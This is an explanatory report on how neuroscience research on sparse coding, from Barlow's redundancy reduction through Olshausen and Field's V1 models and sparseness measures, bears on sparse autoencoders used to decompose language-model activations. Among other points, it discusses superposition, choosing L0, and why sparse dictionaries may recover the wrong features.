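# What neuroscience research on sparse coding implies for feature decomposition in language models

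## Sparse coding and its use on language models

Sparse coding represents each input as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger set, called a dictionary, with both the elements and the weights fitted to data. Neuroscientists adopted it to explain why sensory neurons respond to the stimuli they do, and have since tested it in vision, smell and memory. Since 2022, researchers in AI interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, have applied the same mathematics to language models to try to split their internal activity into parts that a person can name.

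### Barlow's proposal

A neuron communicates by sending brief, all-or-nothing electrical impulses. Its firing rate is the number of impulses it sends per second. A flash of light changes the firing rates of many neurons in the eye, and the resulting pattern passes through several relays before and within the cerebral cortex.

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) asked what sensory relays are for. His most developed answer was that they recode messages to reduce redundancy, in the technical sense of the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused, while losing little information. For simplicity, he assumed that nerve fibres are noiseless and, at any instant, either carry an impulse or do not. Under these assumptions, a relay can economise only by reducing the average number of impulses. The best code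 therefore uses the fewest impulses for the most common inputs and more for rare ones.

Barlow's smallest example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two fibres leaving it. Suppose A and B are usually silent, and B hardly ever fires without A. Silence is the most common input, so the relay encodes it with no impulses. B firing alone is the rarest, so the relay encodes it by firing both output fibres. However the two remaining inputs are assigned to the two remaining outputs, one output fibre fires exactly when A and B differ. Neither A alone nor B alone can explain when that fibre fires. This led Barlow to predict that neurons further along a pathway may respond to features that are complicated in physical terms.

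The sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, and the extra cells allow it to carry the same information with fewer impulses. Ten fibres, each firing half the time, can carry 1,024 different messages using an average of five impulses per message. If each message has its own fibre, it takes only one impulse, but the code needs 1,024 fibres. Barlow speculated, "for entertainment only", about an extreme version of such a code. He noted that a skilled writer evokes a complex scene with about four words a second, chosen from a vocabulary of some 10,000. He suggested that a brain activating one cell out of a million every tenth of a second might represent everything a person experiences at a given moment, with each cell firing about once a day.

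In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow developed these ideas into five "dogmas". One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Another is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing a pattern of events about as complex as the events a word describes. A third is that a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its "trigger feature" is present.

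Barlow (2001) took back part of this view in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, judging that he had put too much weight on compression and on economy in the number of neurons. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, has about a billion neurons. He had once hoped that most of those neurons were almost always silent, but he now found no convincing evidence for it. If most are active more often, both capacity and redundancy increase between the eye and the cortex.

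Barlow's earlier argument for keeping few units active was about the resources needed to send a message, but his later one was about learning. An animal needs to estimate how often things happen, and it can easily count an event when some unit is active only for that event. Ten binary units used densely can distinguish about 1,000 inputs, but in the simpler of two models that Barlow built with Gardner-Medwin, a brain would need about 1,000 units to count those inputs reliably.

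### Dense, sparse and local codes

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, classify codes by the average share of units that are active for one item. In a dense code with N units, each either on or off, about half are on for any item, and every combination can stand for something different. In a local code, each item has its own unit, such as a "grandmother cell" that fires only for one's grandmother. A sparse distributed code uses a small number K of the N units for each item, and items can share units. Olshausen, in *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, gives its capacity as roughly N to the power K. The exact count for a fixed K is smaller by a factor of about K!, but still very large.

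| Code | Units active per item | Items that N units can represent | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | N | 100 |
| Sparse distributed | K, far below N | N! / (K! (N − K)!) | about 75 million for K = 5 |
| Dense | about N/2 | 2^N | about 10^30 |

Dense codes have by far the largest capacity, but most of it has no use. Földiák and Endres point out that about 40 extra neurons are enough to multiply a dense code's capacity by the number of moments in a lifetime. Dense codes are also harder to read, because a decoder must take the whole population into account. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, adds that they are slow to learn from, that new associations interfere with old ones, and that only one item can be represented at a time. With a local code, a network can attach a response to an item in a single trial, but nothing it learns about one item carries over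 to any other, and losing a unit means losing the item it represents.

Sparse codes avoid the main drawbacks of dense and local codes. A single layer of connections can often read them, they can represent several items at once, and learning carries over between items only where their patterns overlap. In *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, Olshausen and Field (2004) list four possible benefits for a brain: greater storage in associative memory, a code that makes the structure of sensory input explicit, easier reading by later stages, and lower energy use.

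Sparseness alone does not determine what the units stand for. Földiák imagines a code that assigns each item a few randomly chosen units, much as computers assign arbitrary codes to characters. Such a code can be exactly as sparse as one in which each unit marks a meaningful property of the item. It lets a reader identify the item, but similar items need not share units, so the code does not describe the item and offers no sensible basis for generalising. Földiák and Endres suggest why a search for sparse components might still find meaningful ones. An image of millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions. To the extent that the world is sparse in this way, a sparse description has some chance of identifying those causes.

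### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the model's main vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that each component of a layer reads from and adds its output to. Some of those components, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), contain units that researchers also call neurons. Each one takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and outputs a number rather than impulses.

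Many neurons in a language model respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. This complicates the obvious way to interpret a model, which is to ask what each neuron responds to. A researcher could reasonably call something a neuron for blue if its value were high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if changing that value pushed the model's output towards or away from blue things. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, because no operation there singles out the individual coordinates.

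A feature is a property that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Each neuron then contributes to many features, which makes it polysemantic.

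The scheme works only if few features are active at once. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is how far the activation extends along its arrow, with negative results counted as zero. When one feature is active, its reading is 1 and the other two results are −0.5, which count as zero, so two dimensions represent three features without error. When two features are active together, each reads 0.5, half its true value. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

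In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in toy models. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks trained on frequently active features represented only as many as they had dimensions and dropped the rest, but those trained on rarely active features represented more features than they had dimensions, with some interference between them.

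It is less certain whether large language models also use superposition. Barez and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis for these models and warn against inferring it from polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### From images to language models

If a network does store features in superposition, finding them is a sparse coding problem. The equation that vision science and interpretability share is

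h ≈ Dz, with few nonzero entries in z.

For a language model, h is the activation. Each column of D is one dictionary element, a direction in the same space as h, and z holds the weight on each element. The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more elements than h has dimensions. Methods such as principal component analysis cannot produce one because they find at most d directions in d dimensions.

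Vision scientists had worked on this equation since the 1990s. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) fitted a dictionary to patches of natural images and obtained elements resembling the patterns that drive certain V1 cells. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined what an overcomplete code would imply for the brain. Signal processing researchers developed their own algorithms for the problem during the same period. Most of these methods search for z anew on every input, which Barez and colleagues say does not scale to modern language models.

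A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small network. Its first half, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and, in the basic version, sets negative values to zero. The output is a long list of numbers, one for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents here, because a latent may or may not match a feature of the model. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small on average:

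‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the latents, weighted by λ. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They also fix each direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

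Work on superposition turned to SAEs soon after the toy models. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, made artificial activations from random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions. They made some features occur more often than others and some occur together, then trained a basic SAE on the data. They had half expected the SAE to find false directions that still lowered the loss, and were slightly surprised that the decoder's directions came out close to the originals. The SAE still recovered almost all the features when it had up to eight times as many latents as there were true features. They also tried the method on a small six-layer language model, but the results differed enough from the artificial case that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Larger trials followed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) fitted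 SAEs with up to 34 million latents to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

### Where the two uses differ

In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) presents sparsity as a common thread between brains and AI. Both fields use the same sparse coding equation, but the sparse coefficients represent neurons' activity in neuroscience, whereas in language models the neurons' activations are the data being decomposed.

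In the vision models, h is an image and each entry of z is a prediction of a neuron's activity. The theory implies that real V1 cells are quiet most of the time and respond to patterns like those in D, which experimenters can test by recording the cells' impulses with electrodes. In language models, h is already the activity of the network's units, and nobody assumes that this activity is sparse. Barez and colleagues state that sparsity describes the number of features active on a token, not the activation vector itself. The entries of z belong to the SAE, a second network that researchers attach afterwards, and the language model need not contain any units that match them.

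A dense vector can be a linear mixture of a sparse code. Foldiak and Endres note that if a linear function can compute an output from a sparse code, another linear function can compute the same output from any invertible linear mixture of that code, even though the mixture may look far less sparse. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to recover the unmixed code. When there are more features than dimensions, the mixture is generally not invertible, so recovery depends on the additional assumption that few features are active at once.

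The closest biological counterpart to an activation may therefore be the optic nerve, a narrow channel whose signals spread out over many more cortical cells. The SAE would then correspond to V1. This parallel is an inference from Barlow's cell counts, not a claim he made. It is imperfect because V1 is part of the animal and sends its output to other brain areas, while in ordinary use no part of the language model receives the SAE's output.

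### Five premises

A researcher who treats an SAE's latents as the features of a language model has to accept five premises. Barez and colleagues discuss most of the issues involved, but the single argument connecting them and the comparisons with neuroscience at each step are this report's inferences from how the method works.

1. Activations are sums of feature directions. A stronger feature should contribute a longer arrow in the same direction, and features should combine by addition. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They list counterexamples, among them features that interact nonlinearly and features spread over several interacting subspaces. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to about a third with no description in terms of latents.

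2. Few features are active at once. An SAE cannot establish this by itself, because the penalty pushes its latents towards zero whatever the activations contain. On Claude 3 Sonnet fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, but that figure reflects the chosen penalty as well as the model. Neuroscientists can at least measure the activity of cells without first fitting a sparse model to it.

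3. Optimising reconstruction and sparsity recovers those features and not another set. In the artificial data from Conjecture, an SAE with too weak a penalty rebuilt the activations well while its directions matched the true ones poorly. Low error is therefore no proof of success, and with a real language model there is no list of true features to compare against. Latents that make sense to a reader do not settle the matter either: according to Barez and colleagues, dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

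4. A unit that seems to respond to one thing represents that thing. Researchers usually name a latent after looking at the passages of text that activate it most. Földiák describes the corresponding trap in recordings from monkeys, where a cell that appears selective for faces might be responding to two roughly collinear bars, since most faces have eyebrows. Even a correct name leaves open what the size of the response means. For Barlow a high rate signalled certainty that the feature was present, whereas interpretability researchers commonly read a latent's value as the strength of the feature.

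5. The model uses these features. Barez and colleagues build this into their definition: a feature must be causally relevant to the expression of its concept, and not merely predictive of it. Templeton and colleagues changed the values of chosen latents and saw the model's output change in ways that fitted their interpretations. They also wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. A dictionary could rebuild every activation accurately and still divide it along lines that make no difference to any later layer.

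## How sparseness is measured

In neuroscience, a "sparse" code can mean that few cells respond to any one stimulus (population sparseness) or that each cell responds to few stimuli (lifetime sparseness). A code can have either property without the other, so readers need to know which one a sparseness figure measures to interpret it.

### The formulas

Most studies compute both from one formula. Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls introduced its core in 1991, and William Vinje and Jack Gallant rescaled it in 2000 so that it runs from 0 to 1:

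S = [1 − (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, the r values are one neuron's firing rates in response to n stimuli. For population sparseness, they are the rates of n neurons in response to one stimulus. The fraction inside the brackets is the square of the mean rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. When all the rates are the same, the fraction is 1 and S is 0. When only one rate is above zero, the fraction is 1/n and S is 1. If k of the n rates are equal and the rest are zero, S is (n − k)/(n − 1), which for large n is close to the share of rates that are zero.

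Berkes, White and Fiser point out in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that multiplying every rate by a constant leaves S unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. A neuron with rates of 10, 0, 0 and 0 impulses per second scores 1. If 5 impulses per second are added to each rate, it scores 0.33, although its preferred stimulus still evokes 10 more impulses per second than the others. Rates that follow an exponential distribution score 0.5.

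Berkes and colleagues also measure activity sparseness, which is 1 minus the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a chosen threshold at a given moment. This measure is easy to understand, but it does not reflect how strongly the active neurons fire.

### Four neurons and four stimuli

Suppose four neurons all fire 10 impulses per second in response to stimulus 1 and stay silent for stimuli 2, 3 and 4. Each neuron's mean rate is 2.5, whose square is 6.25, and the mean of its squared rates is 25. Dividing 6.25 by 25 gives 0.25, so lifetime sparseness is (1 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1. For stimulus 1, however, all four neurons fire equally, so population sparseness is 0. For the other three stimuli, population sparseness is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Berkes and colleagues discard moments when no neuron fires.

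| Pattern of firing | Lifetime sparseness | Population sparseness | Activity sparseness, averaged over stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four neurons fire to stimulus 1 only | 1 for every neuron | 0 for stimulus 1, undefined for the rest | 0.75 |
| One neuron fires to all four stimuli, the others never fire | 0 for that neuron, undefined for the rest | 1 for every stimulus | 0.75 |
| Each neuron fires to a different stimulus | 1 for every neuron | 1 for every stimulus | 0.75 |

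Only the last pattern identifies the stimulus. The pattern in which one neuron does all the firing is an extreme case of what Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) call pseudosparseness in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*. They measure it by correlating a population's responses to different stimuli. The average correlation is 0 if each stimulus activates an unrelated set of cells and 1 if the same cells always respond in the same proportions. It was at least 0.59 in every set of macaque recordings they examined, so a high population sparseness score there did not mean that different stimuli activated separate groups of cells.

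Activity sparseness averages 0.75 in all three patterns because each contains four of the sixteen possible responses. The average number of active units does not depend on which units are active at which times.

### What changes the figure

Activity sparseness depends on the threshold used to define activity. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, used a threshold of four impulses for groups of eight simulated neurons and noted that a higher threshold gives a higher sparseness value. *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations* counts a neuron in mouse visual cortex as responsive when its firing rate is more than two standard deviations above its mean. Because these thresholds differ, the resulting percentages are not comparable.

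The length of the time bin also affects lifetime sparseness. Suppose a neuron fires exactly once every 100 milliseconds for a second. With 10-millisecond bins, it is silent in 90 of the 100 bins and has a lifetime sparseness of 0.91. With 100-millisecond bins, every count is the same and the score is 0. Zylberberg and DeWeese consider lifetime sparseness the more ambiguous measure for this reason.

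The number of recorded cells also affects some measures of sparseness. Lehky and colleagues use kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails of the response distribution are and is 0 for a bell curve. In recordings from V1, 66 cells gave an average kurtosis of 2.2, while populations of ten gave −0.7. When they drew random groups of ten from the 66, the difference almost disappeared.

Graham emphasises in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that no code is sparse for every possible input, so the choice of stimuli also affects measured sparseness. *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse vibrissal cortex* (Buchan, Gothard and van Rheede, 2019) discusses recordings by Ranjbar-Slamloo and Arabzadeh from the part of mouse cortex that serves the whiskers. A mechanical device that moved a whisker in a standard way activated 23% of the regular-spiking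 cells, but 84% responded when the experimenters touched the whiskers by hand in various ways. Many of the apparently silent cells therefore did respond to other stimuli.

Even with natural images, a small sample can give a poor estimate of a neuron's sparseness. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* measures lifetime sparseness by the skewness of a neuron's responses. It compares the values for macaque neurons recorded on 75 images with a model's predictions for 1.2 million images. The correlation was 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4, a later visual area. The study presents this as support for its model, but more than half of the variation between cells remains unexplained. Either the model is imperfect or 75 images are too few to determine how selective a cell is, and probably both are true.

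Anaesthesia can raise or lower measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues showed rats a film and found that all three of their sparseness measures rose in V1 as they increased the dose of isoflurane. In the mouse whisker recordings, population sparseness for a strong stimulus was 0.73 in awake animals and 0.31 in anaesthetised ones, but for a weaker stimulus it was almost the same in both. Buchan and colleagues suggest that urethane, a different anaesthetic, makes the activity of neighbouring cells rise and fall together, so that a strong stimulus activates many of them at once.

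### Why a high value is not evidence of optimisation

Berkes and colleagues argue that a high sparseness score is not enough to support sparse coding as a theory of the cortex, because there is no reference value to judge it against. Neurons that are selective for any reason will produce a high score, whether or not the code is optimised for sparseness.

Zylberberg and DeWeese distinguish relative sparseness, whether one network is sparser than another, from absolute sparseness, whether a network is sparse at all. Researchers have not agreed on a boundary for absolute sparseness, and the theory does not provide one, because a free parameter determines how sparse the standard models become. In Olshausen and Field's model, this parameter is the weight on the activity penalty. In Zylberberg and DeWeese's own model, it is a target firing rate. Different settings would lead to different predictions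 for the same animal.

Graham considers sparseness more meaningful, regarding it as a signature of efficient learning. He argues that learning almost any task from natural inputs leads to sparse representations, even when nothing in the training rewards them. If he is right, a high sparseness value may be evidence that a system has learned the structure of its environment, but it is even weaker evidence that sparseness was the objective. Comparisons between conditions are more informative, which is why Berkes and colleagues relied on them.

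### L0 and feature density

The usual measure for an SAE is L0, the average number of latents with a nonzero value on a token. With N latents, activity sparseness at a threshold of zero is 1 − L0/N, so it carries the same information. Researchers have good reason to report L0 instead. The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet has roughly 300 active latents out of 34 million, which gives an activity sparseness of 0.99999, and adding latents that hardly ever fire would raise it further.

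Feature density is the share of tokens on which a given latent is active. It is the counterpart of lifetime sparseness, but the scale is reversed, so a lower density means a sparser latent. The densities of all the latents add up to the average L0, because both equal the total number of nonzero activations divided by the number of tokens. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an average L0 of 200 therefore has an average density of about 0.6%. If L0 and the number of latents are fixed, training can change only how the activity is distributed among the latents. Some may fire on a large fraction of tokens, while "dead" latents never fire.

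The experimenter chooses L0. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so k is the L0 (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so the count can vary from token to token around an average of k. The basic SAE controls L0 indirectly through the penalty weight λ. The penalty switches some latents off but also shrinks the values of those that stay active, so those values understate how strongly a feature is present. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, also use a penalty. Some researchers adjust the penalty automatically during training until L0 reaches a target.

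A TopK SAE with k set to 50 cannot have an L0 above 50, whatever the activations contain, so its L0 reflects the choice of k and is not a finding about the language model.

### Training with the wrong L0

Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a matter of preference. A lower value gives shorter descriptions and a higher value gives better reconstruction, and researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that a wrong L0 makes an SAE learn the wrong directions.

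Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest test used artificial activations built from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so the true L0, the average number of features active at once, was 2. One feature, f₀, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of f₀. When f₀ tended to be absent while the others were active, those latents acquired a negative component of f₀ instead. They acquired no component of f₀ when it was uncorrelated with the other features.

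A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 still learned many of them, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

The cause is the reconstruction error itself. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true features had an error of 4.88. A small calculation in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per input. Feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, features 1 and 2 occur together 40% of the time, and neither occurs the other 20% of the time. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 has no error when that feature is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4. A latent that combines the two directions in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4 represents neither case exactly, but its errors are about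 0.31 when feature 1 is alone and 0.08 when both are present, for a lower average of 0.15.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, when some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, whereas the mixing in the five-feature experiment disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. The proof covers a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, which may explain the difference. A researcher who compared SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity would reject the correct one in favour of a mixed one.

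### Looking for the right L0

The true L0 is unknown for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for it indirectly, by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. These directions become more alike when many latents contain a piece of the same feature. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the measure to BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few latents were also best at detecting properties of the text when L0 was near 200. This agreement is the best evidence that the measure tracks something real. Most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

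The figure of 200 is approximate. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single value may not suit every latent. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. For an SAE with 25 latents, trained on the data with 50 features, it was close to 7.6 instead of 11, because the SAE could represent only the more common features. An L0 of 200 is therefore a reasonable setting for a particular SAE, but it is not a count of the features active in Gemma.

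Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried choosing L0 by adjusting it during training to minimise the similarity of the latents. This worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. L0 had to start high and come down, because an SAE that began with too low an L0 never fully recovered. JumpReLU SAEs were less sensitive to their settings, and on artificial data they settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 to choose the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the data, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this requires candidates with nearly equal reconstruction error. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds a penalty to TopK SAEs trained on image data and selects the penalty strength that makes latents respond most consistently to one kind of thing, provided that reconstruction gets no worse.

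Even with a well-chosen L0, an SAE may not separate features accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a harder artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. It included correlated features and hierarchies of general and specific ones. They trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each, since SAEs on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features, and varied L0 from 15 to 45. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when the features were absent. No SAE scored above about 0.88 at any L0 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, where 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained most of the information that the SAEs failed to separate.

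## The sparse coding model of visual cortex and what it explained

For thirty years, researchers have compared learned dictionaries with recordings from individual cells in V1. This comparison is the longest-running test of whether sparse coding recovers the code a system uses.

Simple cells in visual cortex respond roughly as linear filters. Each has a receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that drives it. A typical receptive field is localised (it covers a small part of the visual scene), oriented (it prefers edges or bars at a particular angle) and bandpass (it responds to detail of a particular fineness). A Gabor function, which is a wave that fades out in all directions from a centre, describes most of these fields well. By the mid-1990s several groups had trained learning algorithms on natural images to try to obtain such fields, but none had produced a set that combined all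 three properties and could also represent any image.

### The 1996 model

Olshausen and Field applied the sparse coding equation to patches of images:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at point (x, y), φᵢ is an element and aᵢ is its weight. The weights change from patch to patch while the elements stay the same.

Principal component analysis also fits this equation, but it uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its components spread across the whole patch, and they look the same if the images are replaced by noise with the same average amount of coarse and fine detail. Edges depend on relations among many pixels at once, so Olshausen and Field needed an objective that was sensitive to those relations. They minimised

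E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

This has the same two parts as the SAE objective, with σ as a scaling constant. For S they tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results. All three penalise spreading activity over several elements. With σ = 1, for example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but the logarithmic penalty is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second. The penalty can also be read as an assumption about how likely each weight is to take each value before anyone has seen the image. The logarithmic version corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails.

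Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed and the weights for one patch settle according to

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

The term bᵢ measures how well element i matches the patch, and Cᵢⱼ measures how much elements i and j overlap, so an element loses activity when other active elements already account for the same part of the image. The last term pulls every weight towards zero. In the second step, each element changes by a small amount proportional to the average of aᵢ(I − Î), where Î is the reconstruction, so an element that was active moves towards what the reconstruction missed.

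Olshausen and Field first tried the method on artificial images made from known sparse components (single pixels, gratings or overlapping Gabor functions), and it recovered all three types. They then took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and filtered them, because coarse structure accounts for most of the variance in such images and would otherwise dominate the error. They trained a dictionary of 192 elements, starting from random values, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It stabilised after about 400,000 patches.

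Nearly all the resulting elements were localised, oriented and bandpass. On average, they responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. The figures for simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and 2, which Olshausen and Field called reasonably similar. Training raised the kurtosis of the weights from 7 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. The kurtosis was already 7 with random elements because the search for sparse weights itself produced much heavier tails than a normal distribution has. Sparse weights alone therefore did not show that the dictionary was good.

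In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field used overcomplete dictionaries. When elements overlap, several combinations can describe the same patch, and the sparsity penalty selects one with few active elements. A unit's response therefore depends on which other elements are available, so it is not a purely linear function of the image. Olshausen and Field proposed that this could explain the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells, and they used it to predict how cells should influence each other.

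The model is not a literal description of cortex. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) relay two objections from Patrik Hoyer in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. First, the model's weights can be negative, but firing rates cannot. Second, its input carries positive and negative values in one channel, whereas V1 receives increases and decreases in brightness through separate cells. Later models avoid negative weights by pairing each element with a copy of opposite sign, or by forbidding them.

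### Comparison with recorded cells

Comparing pictures of filters by eye leaves a lot of room for judgement, but Ringach (2002) made the comparison quantitative in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*. He recorded simple cells in macaques, discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes might have moved, and fitted a Gabor function to each of the remaining 70 fields. He then described each field by the width and length of its envelope, measured in cycles of the wave. Round blobs have low values on both, and fields with many alternating light and dark stripes have high ones.

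Ringach did the same for filters that Olshausen supplied from a sparse coding model, and for filters from independent component analysis (ICA), a related method that looks for statistically independent components. Both sets had more stripes than the real cells and lacked the blob-like fields, broadly tuned for orientation, that are common in monkey V1. An earlier paper, van Hateren and van der Schaaf's *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, was more favorable to ICA. It reported that the filters matched macaque cells well in length, aspect ratio, and the ranges of detail and orientation each responded to, but not in the fineness of detail each preferred.

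In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, Rehn and Sommer (2006) traced the mismatch to the kind of sparseness the model used. The 1996 penalty is "soft", meaning that it limits total activity but lets many units be slightly active. They replaced it with a "hard" penalty on the number of active units and trained both versions with three times as many units as input dimensions. The soft version produced edge detectors but missed the blobs and the fields with many stripes. The hard version produced the full range, and the distribution of its fields' widths and lengths closely matched that of 146 macaque cells. Their explanation is that a network with very few active units per patch fits each receptive field to a small, tightly selected set of patches.

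This was a real improvement, but it came partly from fitting. For each model, Rehn and Sommer tried sparseness settings spanning several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields best matched the biological data. The two studies also disagree about the original model. Ringach found that its fields had too many stripes, while Rehn and Sommer found that too few of its fields had many stripes. They used different implementations, which suggests that sparse coding's predictions depend on details the theory leaves open.

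The choice between soft and hard sparseness resembles the choice between the basic SAE and a TopK SAE, although none of these papers makes this comparison. In the vision models, the type of sparseness affected the shapes of the elements as well as how many were active. Rehn and Sommer also pruned small values from the soft code and readjusted the rest, but the resulting code reconstructed images significantly worse than the network trained with the hard penalty.

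To update one connection, the learning rule in both models uses the activity and receptive fields of many other units, information that is probably not available at a real synapse. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, built a network called SAILnet that does not need this information. Its units send discrete impulses, and each connection changes according to its current strength and the activity of the two units it joins. Units that tend to fire together come to inhibit each other, and each unit adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate near a target. Zylberberg and colleagues proved that these local rules approximate the nonlocal rule when activity is sparse and uncorrelated.

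With 1,536 units, six times the number of pixels in a patch, SAILnet learned blobs, Gabor-like fields and elongated edge detectors. Its fields covered the whole range of widths and lengths in the macaque data, which is a weaker result than matching how common each shape is. The comparison also included only 116 of the 250 macaque cells in the dataset, because the procedure for fitting Gabor functions failed on the others, so it doesn't show whether SAILnet accounts for those cells.

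### Other objectives that give similar filters

Several other objectives also produce the match with simple cells, so the match is not strong evidence for sparse coding. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, trained an ICA network on 17,595 patches from four natural scenes. Their objective maximised the information in the network's outputs after a fixed S-shaped function was applied to them, and it had no sparsity penalty. For suitable data, this makes the outputs as independent of each other as possible. Most of the 144 filters were localised and oriented, much like the elements from 1996.

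ICA is too close to sparse coding to count as an independent alternative. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) describe sparse coding as a generalisation of ICA that allows for noise and overcomplete dictionaries. Rehn and Sommer observe that ICA is usually optimised for outputs whose distribution has a sharper peak at zero than a bell curve, which is nearly the same as soft sparseness. They also list objectives less similar to sparse coding, including codes that are robust to changes of position and size, and responses that change slowly over time. Researchers had obtained receptive fields like those of simple cells from both.

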